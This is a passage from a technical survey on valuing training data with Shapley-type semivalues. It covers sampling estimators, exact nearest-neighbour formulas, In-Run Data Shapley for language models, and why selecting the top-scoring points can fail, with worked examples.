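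The table is a drawback for large datasets, since with 100,000 points it has 20 billion entries and takes up about 160 gigabytes. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) replaced it with one running total per point and also removed the factor of log n. Earlier proofs had bounded each point's error separately and added up the n chances of failure. The new proof bounds the error of the whole list of values at once, and on the order of n/ε² models are enough for all the commonly used semivalues.

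In their formula, the expected squared error for a fixed number of models is proportional to a factor that depends on the rule. In large datasets, this factor equals the square of the average of 1/√(t(1−t)) under the rule's mixing measure.

| Semivalue | Cost factor |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 4 |
| Shapley | 9.9 |
| Beta(4,1) | 15 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.05 | 21 |
| Beta(16,1) | 53 |

If the utilities are equally large, the Shapley value therefore needs about 2.5 times as many models as the Banzhaf value for the same absolute error, and Beta(16,1) needs about 13 times as many. The Banzhaf value still needs the fewest models, but its advantage is a constant factor instead of one that grows with n. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Beta(16,1), because its values are usually larger, which makes larger errors acceptable.

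### Removing the predictable part

The expected squared error also grows with the average squared utility. Subtracting a constant from every utility can reduce this error without changing any semivalue. If the models' accuracies are all between 89% and 91%, subtracting 90% from each reduces the average square at least 7,900-fold. Adalina extends this idea by subtracting a function that has zero semivalues and matches the utilities as closely as possible, which it estimates as it samples.

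Witter and colleagues reduce the noise further with regression adjustment. They fit a simple function f to the sampled utilities, compute the semivalues of f exactly, and apply the reuse estimator only to the residuals, U − f. Because semivalues are linear, adding the two results gives an estimate of the semivalue of U. If f predicts the utilities well, the residuals are small, and so is the noise in the estimate.

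For the six sampled subsets, the best-fitting function that adds a fixed amount for each point has a baseline of 5.83 and adds 12.5 for a, 15 for b and 12.5 for c. The residuals contribute nothing here because the fit and the correction use the same subsets, so these amounts are the final estimates. The largest error falls from 7.92 to 1.25 because fitting all three points together separates a's effect from the effects of the other points in its subsets. The estimates still tie a and c, although a should be higher.

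Using the same subsets for the fit and the correction can bias the estimates when f is more flexible. Witter and colleagues therefore also offer a version that fits f on one part of the sample and computes the correction from the other. In tests on eight datasets, their estimators' errors were as little as a third of the best previous estimator's for Shapley values, and as little as 1/390 for other semivalues. These tests divided a prediction among a model's input features, so each utility required only running a model. The most accurate version uses decision trees for f and needs many samples to perform best, which is a bigger drawback for training data because each sample requires a training run.

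*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the correction reliably improves estimates of single players' values. For interactions among groups of players, however, it can add more noise than the bias it removes.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that, to a first approximation, the error of most of these estimators depends only on how they draw subsets and what function they subtract from the utility. Some subtract one explicitly, as regression adjustment does, and others subtract nothing. Wang and Jia's Banzhaf estimator subtracts one implicitly, because dividing by the actual number of sampled subsets with and without i has the same effect as subtracting a constant for each group. The approximation is accurate once the number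 of trained models is about n times a power of log n, which is feasible.

The paper's estimator, EASE, makes both choices to minimise this error. It trains a first batch of models, fits a function to their utilities, and then draws more subsets from the regions where the fit is poor. For a range of semivalues, it had lower errors than existing estimators using the same number of utilities.

The near-linear guarantees hold the total error fixed, but the values shrink as the dataset grows, so keeping the error small relative to them takes more than a near-linear number of models. Suppose 1,000 training points together raise accuracy by 50 percentage points, so the average Shapley value is 0.05 percentage points, and suppose the leftovers after subtraction are typically one percentage point. Reducing the typical error to the size of the average value then takes about 4,000 models. With 10,000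 training points and the same total gain, it takes about 400,000, because the average value is ten times smaller and the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the target error.

### Predicting utilities

Another option is to train only some of the models and predict the utilities of the rest. Pham and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They measure the similarity of two subsets by how far the data in one would have to move to match the other. If two hospitals have nearly identical records, the utility of a model trained with one hospital's data therefore helps predict the utility of a model trained with the other's. The uncertainty estimates also help choose which subset to train on next. The method suits a market with a modest number of data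 owners, because the time to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trained models.

Ghorbani and Zou had proposed another way to reduce computation for neural networks, called Gradient Shapley. It trains a model for one pass over the data in random order, one point at a time, and credits each point with the change in performance after its update. This avoids retraining the model each time a point is added. Because the values reflect only one pass of training, they are less informative about networks that need many passes.

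### Exact values for nearest-neighbour classifiers

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, no training is necessary and exact values are cheap. Jia and colleagues found the method for the Shapley value, again with the share of correct labels among the K nearest points as the utility. Sort the training points by distance from the test case, with point 1 the nearest, and let c_i be 1 if point i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. If there are at least K points, the values follow from the farthest point inwards:

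value of point n = c_n / n

value of point i = value of point i+1 + (c_i − c_(i+1)) × min(K, i) / (K × i)

The recursion works because points i and i + 1 are almost interchangeable. Swapping one for the other in a subset changes the utility only if exactly one of them has the correct label and fewer than K nearer points are present, and the change is then 1/K. Under the Shapley weights, the number of nearer points present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so the chance that it is below K is min(K, i)/i.

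When K = 1 and three points have correct, wrong and correct labels, from nearest to farthest, the farthest gets 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. These values add up to 1, which is the utility of the full set because the nearest label is correct. Sorting takes most of the computation, so the running time per test case is on the order of n log n. The same recursion works for any semivalue if the chance that fewer than K nearer points are present is computed from that semivalue's mixing measure.

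Zhang and colleagues solved a harder version for the Banzhaf value, where the utility is 1 if the K nearest points vote for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A point then matters only when it tips the vote, so neighbouring points no longer differ by a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues count the subsets in which each point tips the vote without listing every subset. They build up the counts from smaller problems, recording the subset's size, total vote and farthest voter. With equal votes, the time for n points is proportional to nK², so 10,000 points and K = 5 take on the order of 250,000 steps per test case.

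If nearer points have larger votes, the time grows to the order of W × K × n², where W is the largest possible total vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that some dependence on W is probably unavoidable, because the general problem is as hard as counting decisive voters in a weighted election. Their method doesn't extend to predicting numbers instead of labels.

Both algorithms are exact, but only for nearest-neighbour models, which few people want to deploy by themselves. The usual remedy is to convert images or text into lists of numbers with a large pretrained network, then apply the nearest-neighbour vote to those numbers. The resulting values measure the data's contribution to the vote. Because values depend on the type of model, they may not match the data's contribution to the network that the buyer will use.

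### Following a single training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining by treating each step of an ordinary training run as a game. At each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes each one's gradient (the direction of parameter change that would increase its loss fastest), and moves the parameters against the sum of the gradients. The players are the examples in the batch, and the utility of a subset is how much the loss on a validation example would fall if only that subset contributed to that step. By linearity, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values over the steps.

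A single training step changes the network only slightly, so the fall in validation loss is nearly linear in the update. Under this approximation, each example contributes the same amount regardless of which others are included. That amount is the learning rate times the dot product of the example's gradient and the validation example's gradient. An example has a positive value if its update would also lower the validation loss. In experiments on GPT-2, the error in the approximated utility was generally below 10%.

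When examples don't interact, all semivalues agree by the dummy axiom, so the choice between Shapley, Banzhaf and Beta Shapley has no effect. A more accurate version of the estimate adds the curvature of the loss, which brings in interactions between pairs of examples, and its error was below 4%. The Shapley and Banzhaf values still coincide, since both give each member half of a pair's joint effect. Beta(16,1) would give each member only 1/17 of it.

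Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training many times slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call the ghost dot-product. In a network layer, an example's gradient is a table made by multiplying two lists, the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs. The dot product of two such tables equals the dot product of their input lists times the dot product of their error lists. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the method replaces each table of 2.4 million numbers with two lists totalling 3,840. Training already produces these lists, so the method only adds the validation example to each batch. The simpler version ran at nearly the speed of ordinary training, and the version with curvature ran at about half that speed.

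Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a public collection of texts. Researchers have valued only much smaller datasets by retraining, such as Wang and Jia's 2,000 pictures. About 16% of the passages had negative values. For a validation text about mathematics, scientific papers had by far the highest total value. General web pages had positive values in the earliest training steps, then negative ones, and ended near zero. Retraining cannot reveal such changes because it scores only finished models.

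In another test, the researchers took a training passage, asked a language model to write a new text on a similar topic, and ranked about 320,000 training passages by their value for the new text. The original passage ranked about 142nd on average by this value, compared with 292nd by influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a point from the final model, and about 21,000th by word overlap.

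In-Run Data Shapley is faster because it measures something different. Data Shapley compares models trained from scratch on different subsets, while In-Run Data Shapley starts each step from the parameters reached by training on all the data and compares updates that leave out part of one batch. It doesn't count how an early example changes what the network can learn from later ones. In the three-point game a second copy of a point adds nothing, but in the simpler in-run version a copy in the same batch earns the same credit as the original. The version with curvature reduces the credit for overlap, but only within a batch.

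The values describe one particular model, as MAGIC's attributions do. The validation data must also be available before training starts, unless the developer saves intermediate versions of the network and approximates the values from those.

Most modern networks are trained with Adam rather than the simple update rule in these formulas. Adam rescales each parameter's update according to past gradients, so examples no longer contribute separately to a step. Wang and colleagues used the simple rule as a stand-in for Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for Adam itself. Its estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the stand-in.

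They also estimated Data Shapley values by retraining, once with each update rule, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. This suggests that the value of data depends on the training algorithm, although noise in the estimates could explain part of the disagreement. The correlation doesn't measure the quality of the shortcut, because both sets of values came from retraining.

The Adam version needs a further approximation to run quickly, and the approximate values had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full formula. With this approximation, GPT-2 small trained at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. Ding and colleagues tested the quality of the values on smaller models. With an 82-million-parameter language model and about 1,000 training passages, their method ranked the source of a text on a similar topic 69th on average, while the stand-in ranked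 it 233rd. When the text was a partly verbatim copy, the stand-in still ranked its source only 166th, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that the stand-in ranked such a source first among 320,000. The two experiments differ in model, data and length of training, so the stand-in's reliability seems to depend on the setting.

### Larger language models

Retraining is more realistic when the players are whole datasets instead of single examples, and structure in the training method can further reduce how much is needed. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* covers the stage where developers adjust a language model using pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Several common methods for this stage learn how much to raise or lower the log-probability of each answer relative to the starting model. If training on each dataset reaches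 its exact optimum, a dataset shifts the relative log-probabilities of two answers by the same amount regardless of what the model learned before.

The shifts in log-probability therefore add up. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a log-probability of −10, training on one dataset makes it −8, and training on another makes it −11. The score after both is −10 + 2 − 1 = −9, up to a constant that is the same for all answers to that question. Valuing ten datasets takes ten training runs instead of 1,023. The evaluator still computes a utility for every combination, but this only requires adding stored scores and comparing answers. Real training does not reach the exact optimum, so the reconstruction is approximate.

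Gradient-based methods have reached much larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can score training examples for models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. The speed tests scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, so they test the library on large models but not on a large dataset. The scores are gradient similarities and influence functions, which are not defined by a cooperative game.

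These scores are more closely related to semivalues than they seem, however. TracIn, one method in the library, adds up gradient dot products over saved versions of a network. Wang and colleagues show that its ideal form, which uses every training step, equals the simpler version of In-Run Data Shapley.

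## Whether the highest-scoring points make a good training set

Data values are commonly used for top-m selection, which ranks the training points by score and keeps the m highest. A semivalue measures what a point adds on average to the many subsets it could join, but choosing m points requires knowing which ones work best together.

In the three-point example, the copies a and b each have a Shapley value of 14.17 and c has 11.67, so selecting the top two points keeps both copies and gives a utility of 30. Keeping c with either copy gives 40. Adding the points in the order a, c, b gives the best possible set at every size, but no semivalue can produce that ranking, because symmetry gives the two copies the same score and c can't fall between them.

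Deleting exact copies first would repair this example. But rankings can also fail when no two points are alike.

### Four points that every semivalue scores alike

Suppose four training points a, b, c and d each have utility 10 alone. Their utilities add, except that the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} have higher utility than the sum, and the pairs {a, c} and {b, d} have lower utility.

| Subset | Utility |
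|---|---|
| any one point | 10 |
| a and b, or c and d | 21 |
| a and c, or b and d | 19 |
| a and d, or b and c | 20 |
| any three points | 30 |
| all four points | 40 |

Point a's marginal contributions are easy to list:

| Size of the subset joined | What a adds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 to b, 9 to c, 10 to d | 10 |
| 2 | 10 to {b, c}, 11 to {b, d}, 9 to {c, d} | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

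The other three points have the same averages, because each has one good, one bad and one neutral partner. Every semivalue is a weighted average of the last column, so it gives all four points exactly 10, whatever its weights. Top-2 selection must then break a four-way tie and is as likely to pick the worst pair as the best.

The gap between the pairs can be much larger. Suppose a model faces 40 test cases in four groups of ten. It gets the first group right only if it is trained on both a and b, and the second only if it is trained on both c and d. It gets the third right if it is trained on a or c, and the fourth if it is trained on b or d. Each point alone is worth 10, any three are worth 30, and all four are worth 40, as before. But a and b together are now worth 30, while a and c together are worth 10. Every semivalue still gives each point 10, although the best pair is worth three times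 as much as the worst.

### How much all semivalues miss together

In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) works out how much of a game can be recovered from all its semivalues together. Describing a game on n players takes 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty subset. Fried rewrites the utilities as dividends, where a subset's dividend is the part of its utility that its smaller subsets don't account for. For each player and each subset size, a semivalue uses only the sum of the dividends of all subsets of that size that contain the player.

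There are n such totals for every size from 1 to n − 1, and they are independent. Size n has only one, because the full set is the only subset of that size. All semivalues together therefore give n(n − 1) + 1 = n² − n + 1 independent numbers. That is 91 out of 1,023 for ten players, and 39,801 out of about 10^60 for 200 training points.

In the four-point game, a and b have a joint dividend of 1, and a and c have a joint dividend of −1. Point a belongs to both pairs, so its total for pairs is zero, and the same cancellation happens for the other points. It can't happen with three points, because the three totals determine the three pair dividends. For example, the dividend of a and b is a's total plus b's total minus c's total, all divided by two. Four points have six pair dividends but only four totals, so two dimensions stay hidden. Fried proves that every hidden part of a larger game is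 a combination of alternating circles of four like this one.

Much of this was already known. Fried credits Kleinberg and Weiss with analysing the structure of the space of games in 1985. He also credits Amer, Derks and Giménez, who in 2003 constructed the games that all semivalues miss and proved that they first appear at four players. Hernández-Lamoneda, Juárez and Sánchez-Sánchez modernised the structural analysis in 2007. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, then asked whether the hidden part had any useful structure. Fried answers with the description in terms of dividends and its consequences.

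Four data owners in a market can rearrange how their records interact, as in the four-point game, without changing anyone's payment under any semivalue. A buyer can detect this by also measuring interactions between pairs, but six owners can evade that check. In general, measuring interactions among up to d owners detects any such rearrangement by a group of up to 2d + 1 owners, but larger groups can evade it.

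Fried attributes this loss of information to symmetry. Weighted Shapley values divide each dividend in unequal, preset proportions, and computing them for enough different sets of proportions recovers the whole game. This is impractical for a dataset because the number of values needed grows as fast as the number of subsets.

Fried also suggests that the Shapley value has done well in economics because economists applied it to unusually visible games, and that data markets will be less visible. Visibility is the share of a game's summed squared utilities that lies in the part that can affect semivalues. Among classical games with ten players, dividing the cost of an airport runway scored 0.996, dividing a bankrupt estate 0.982 and weighted voting 0.904. A game with random utilities scored 0.089, or 91/1,023. But Fried did not measure any data markets, and the ranking of the games changed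 when he measured dividends instead of utilities. The random game then scored 0.64 and the bankrupt estate 0.54.

High visibility doesn't make top-m selection safe either. The four-point game has a visibility of 0.9995, and the version in which the best pair is worth three times the worst still has a visibility of 0.95. Most of the summed squares come from the 10 units that each point adds to any subset. This contribution is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which pair is best.

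### No better than a coin, in the worst case

Fried's result concerns all semivalues together, but in practice an analyst usually has only one. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* studies an analyst who knows only the Shapley values and must decide which of two subsets has the higher utility. It scores a decision procedure by adding its worst-case probability of being right when the first subset is at least as good to its worst-case probability of being right when the second is better. Both worst cases are over all possible utility functions. Tossing a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the paper proves that no procedure based only on the Shapley values can score more.

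The proof uses utility functions whose Shapley values are all zero. Choose a group T of at least two points, and let a subset have utility 1 if it contains exactly one member of T and 0 otherwise. In any joining order, the first member of T to arrive adds 1, the second subtracts 1, and the other points change nothing. Each member is equally likely to be first or second, so all the Shapley values are zero. Adding any nonzero multiple of this function to another utility function changes the utilities but not the Shapley values. In a dataset of at least three points, there is always a T for which this raises or lowers the utility of one of the two subsets relative to the other, so the same Shapley values are compatible with either subset having the higher utility.

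The paper illustrates this with three data suppliers and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first scenario, each supplier has data from a different source, and every pair of suppliers has a utility of 2/3. In the second, suppliers 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and supplier 3 has data from C. Suppliers 1 and 2 together have a utility of only 2/3, while 1 and 3 have a utility of 1. Every supplier's Shapley value is 1/3 in both scenarios.

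With only three players, some other semivalue will always reveal the difference, but using it may not lead to a better choice. In the second scenario, Beta(4,1) gives suppliers 1 and 2 a score of 0.53 and supplier 3 a score of 0.33, so top-2 selection picks the only bad pair. Leave-one-out ranks supplier 3 first, so it selects a good pair.

The paper extends its theorem to leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and other semivalues that meet the consistency condition, under which adding a blank record does not change the other records' values. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and a single pair of utility functions with the same values and opposite answers is enough to hold the score at 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out that Shapley values give the right answer for nearly every model people train.

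### Where the ranking does work

The paper also identifies a class of utility functions for which top-m selection by Shapley value is optimal at every m. Each point has a fixed weight, and the utility of a subset is an increasing function of the sum of its weights:

U(S) = f(w_0 + the sum of w_i over the points in S)

The paper calls a utility function monotonically transformed modular if it is a non-decreasing function of the sum of the points' weights. If i has a larger weight than j, replacing j with i never lowers the utility of any subset. The difference between their values is a sum of these changes in utility with non-negative coefficients, so i never scores below j. This holds for any semivalue.

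One example is a kernel classifier, in which each training point votes for its label with a weight that depends on its similarity to the test case. For a single test case, the sum is the votes for the right label minus the votes against it, and f turns the sum into 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With many test cases, each point has a different weight for each case, so the total accuracy usually falls outside the class.

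The three-point example falls outside it too. Point a is worth more alone than c, so a and its copy b must each have a larger weight than c. Then a and b together should be worth at least as much as a and c together, but the first pair is worth 30 and the second is worth 40.

Selecting the highest-scoring points also works well when the data mix clean and bad points, and swapping a bad point for a clean one never lowers the utility of any subset. Shapley values then rank every clean point at least as high as every bad one, and if there are m clean points, top-m selection finds the best set of that size. This fits the results on flipped labels, where semivalues did well. The guarantee does not help in choosing among the clean points.

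The paper's experiments follow this pattern. They used logistic regression on seven datasets, with 200 training points and 2,000 validation points from each. The researchers estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 utilities, more than usual, to keep sampling noise low. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and best utility for each size.

On clean data, top-m selection was sometimes slightly better than the average random subset and sometimes worse, and it fell far short of the best one. It improved as the researchers flipped more labels, and at high rates of flipping it matched or beat the best of the 50,000 random subsets. Small neural networks gave similar results. The researchers scored every subset on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, which should favour top-m selection, so its weak results on clean data are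 unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of test set.

An analyst can check in advance how close a utility function is to the favourable class. The researchers fit a function from that class to the utilities already computed for the Shapley estimates, then divide its mean squared error by the variance of the utilities. They tested this on 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0 and 50% of the labels flipped. When the ratio was small, selecting the highest-scoring points worked well, whether they kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. When it was large, the results varied widely. They warn that the check is less reliable for comparing different datasets than for comparing versions of one dataset.

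### Redundant data

When every point is clean, the main problem with top-m selection is redundancy. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, measure it by curvature. They divide each point's contribution when added to all the other points by its utility alone. The curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. It is 0 if utilities simply add up, and 1 if some point adds nothing once all the others are present.

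Chi and colleagues assume that adding data never hurts and has diminishing returns. They prove that top-m selection by any semivalue then reaches at least (1 − c)² of the best possible utility, where c is the curvature. Two facts explain the square:

- A point's semivalue lies between (1 − c) times its stand-alone utility and the stand-alone utility itself, so ranking by semivalue can lose up to a factor of 1 − c.
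- The utility of the chosen set is at least (1 − c) times the sum of its members' stand-alone utilities, so overlap within the set can cost the same factor again.

In the three-point example without the copy b, a adds 30 alone and 25 to the full set, while c adds 15 alone and 10 to the full set. The curvature is 1/3, and the guarantee is 4/9 of the optimum. Adding the copy raises the curvature to 1, because neither copy adds anything to the full set, and the guarantee drops to zero. One exact duplicate has this effect in a dataset of any size, so the theorem is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. The theorem also doesn't favour any semivalue. Ranking points by stand-alone utility has a better guarantee, one minus the curvature, though nobody would train a real model on points chosen that way.

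Chi and colleagues computed the order of adding points that gives the highest average accuracy over all set sizes. Their method works backwards from the full set and needs the utility of every subset, so it is feasible only for very small pools. On eight datasets, the best of nine existing methods fell 8.4% to 23.8% short of this optimum. A Shapley or Beta Shapley ranking was the best of the nine on five datasets, and random choice was the best on one of the other three.

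They also made points more alike by blending each one's features with those of others in its class. Average accuracy along the Shapley ranking fell from 0.738 with no blending to 0.595 with full blending, and the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley rankings fell to about the same level. The drop fits the theorem, but it can't all be attributed to the ranking, because even the best choice of points should do worse when the points carry less distinct information.

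Bai and Zhi calculate the loss exactly for groups of equal size in their model of interchangeable points. Every point then has the same Shapley value, so selecting the top m points is the same as drawing m points at random. If a large pool has r groups, m random draws cover r(1 − (1 − 1/r)^m) of them on average, or 6.5 when r and m are both ten. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the point that helps the current set most, covers all ten. In an experiment that selected ten points from ten groups, the points with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups and greedy selection covered 9.7.

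The remedy depends on whether the labels identify the groups. If each group is a class, taking the highest scorers from each class separately recovers most of the missing coverage. If the labels are coarser than the groups, the selection must also spread points across the clusters within each class. On CIFAR100 with only coarse labels, this gave 41.9% accuracy on the fine categories, compared with 24.0% for balancing a per-point score across the coarse classes. Neither remedy works when the model's features don't separate the groups. Spreading points across clusters can also fail when data quality varies independently of the groups.

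Greedy selection on the real utility requires about 95,000 training runs to choose 100 points out of 1,000, because each step tests every remaining point. Chi and colleagues replace the utility with an estimate that takes less computation. They link each training example to the validation examples that have the same label and lie within a chosen distance. The estimated utility of a subset is the share of validation examples linked to at least one of its members.

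This estimate predicted the real utilities with a mean squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.089 for the best formula that adds a fixed amount per point. Greedy selection with the estimate clearly beat the data-value rankings for small sets, but only slightly for sets of 500 points, where its average accuracy was 0.828, against 0.821 for Beta Shapley and 0.820 for Data Shapley. In a larger test, Chi and colleagues chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. A version of the method reached an average score of 63.9% on three benchmarks, against 62.8% for random choice.

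### Scoring each validation example separately

Tian and colleagues keep the Shapley values but combine them differently, because a point's total score doesn't show which validation examples the point helps with. On the Pol dataset, they found two training points with the same overall Shapley value, but the correlation between the two points' values for individual validation examples was only 0.18.

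Their method, NASH (Non-linear Aggregation of SHapley-informative components), selects m points as follows:

1. Estimate every training point's Shapley value separately for each validation example, with a utility of 1 if the model gets that example right and 0 if not.
2. For any candidate set, add up its members' values for each validation example.
3. Convert each sum x into −exp(−λx), where λ is a constant the analyst chooses, and add the results across all the examples.
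4. Starting from an empty set, repeatedly add the point that raises this total most, until the set has m points.

By linearity, the separate values need no extra training and average to the ordinary Shapley values, so an analyst can still use them to divide credit. Step 3 applies the curve −exp(−λx) to the sums. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, so further credit counts for less on an example that the chosen points already cover. If step 3 used the sums themselves, the method would reduce to top-m selection.

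Suppose the 40 points of accuracy in the three-point example are 40 test cases. The model needs a or its copy b to get 25 of them right, it needs c for another 10, and any one of the three points is enough for the last 5. Points a and b each have a Shapley value of 1/2 on each of the 25 cases, c has a value of 1 on each of its 10, and all three have 1/3 on each of the last 5. With λ = 2, NASH first adds a, which raises the total by 18.2, compared with 11.1 for c. Adding b would then raise the total by only 7.1, compared with 9.9 for c, so NASH adds c, which gives the best pair. With λ below about 0.81, the curve is too straight, and NASH would add b instead.

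NASH does not find the best pair in the four-point game. In the version with 40 test cases, some cases need both a and b, and others need either a or c. The two points in each group each get 1/2 of the credit, so the values are the same whether two points complement or replace each other. After choosing a, NASH treats b and c as equally redundant and picks d. That pair is worth 20, the average for a random pair, while the best pair is worth 30. The flattening curve accounts for overlap but cannot reward points for complementing each other.

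Tian and colleagues justify the method with the Consistent Player assumption. It says that, for any one validation example, if adding a training point to one subset makes a wrong prediction right, adding it to another never makes a right prediction wrong. Under this assumption, they prove that subsets whose models get an example right have a higher sum of Shapley values for it, on average, than subsets whose models get it wrong. A threshold on the sum can then predict whether a subset succeeds. The thresholds are unknown and differ between examples, so they treat them as random, and the curve in step 3 gives the probability that a given sum reaches the threshold. They based its shape on learning curves, in which accuracy rises quickly and then levels off as data are added.

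On the Wind dataset, with 10,000 contributions sampled for each pair of training and validation points, 0.025% of the contributions broke the assumption for the median training point and 0.16% for the worst. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because a single point rarely changes a given prediction, and a contribution of zero can't break the assumption.

Their bound on the threshold's errors is less reassuring. For a choice of 400 points out of 2,000, they report an error probability of about 0.4%, but their formula gives about 50% with the inputs they list. For another example, with Shapley values about four times smaller, the formula does give an error near 0.01%. Both examples assume a gap of 0.25 between the average sums for successful and failed subsets.

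If all the separate values are non-negative, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in the NASH total, but real datasets contain points with negative values, which weaken this guarantee. Tian and colleagues measured how far the total departs from diminishing returns with a ratio that is 1 when the guarantee fully applies. On the Wind data the ratio was −6.28. Removing the lowest-valued 10% of points raised it to 0.63, and removing 20% raised it to 0.85. They argue that the greedy step would avoid the harmful points anyway. Its totals were far higher than those of 100,000 random subsets, although the total is only a proxy for accuracy.

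Once the values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training points with 5,000 validation examples took 53.4 seconds. Estimating the values takes far longer. The main experiments used 200 training points for logistic regression. For the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B, they used collections of 2,490 to 25,000 texts and approximated fine-tuning with a formula instead of retraining.

NASH produced more accurate models than either random choice or top-m selection by Shapley value at almost every set size. It also improved selection with other semivalues. It still did better when the researchers flipped some of the labels, although flipping labels also helped ordinary top-m selection. The exponential curve worked better than a power law or a logarithm, and all three worked better than a straight line. Performance changed little over a wide range of λ.

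Tian and colleagues judged the chosen sets by validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise. NASH adapts its choice to individual validation examples, so it can fit the validation set more closely than top-m selection can, and some of its advantage may not carry over to new data. An analyst can measure how much carries over by comparing NASH, ordinary top-m selection and random choice on a held-out test set, like the one Ghorbani and Zou used when they removed high-value patients.
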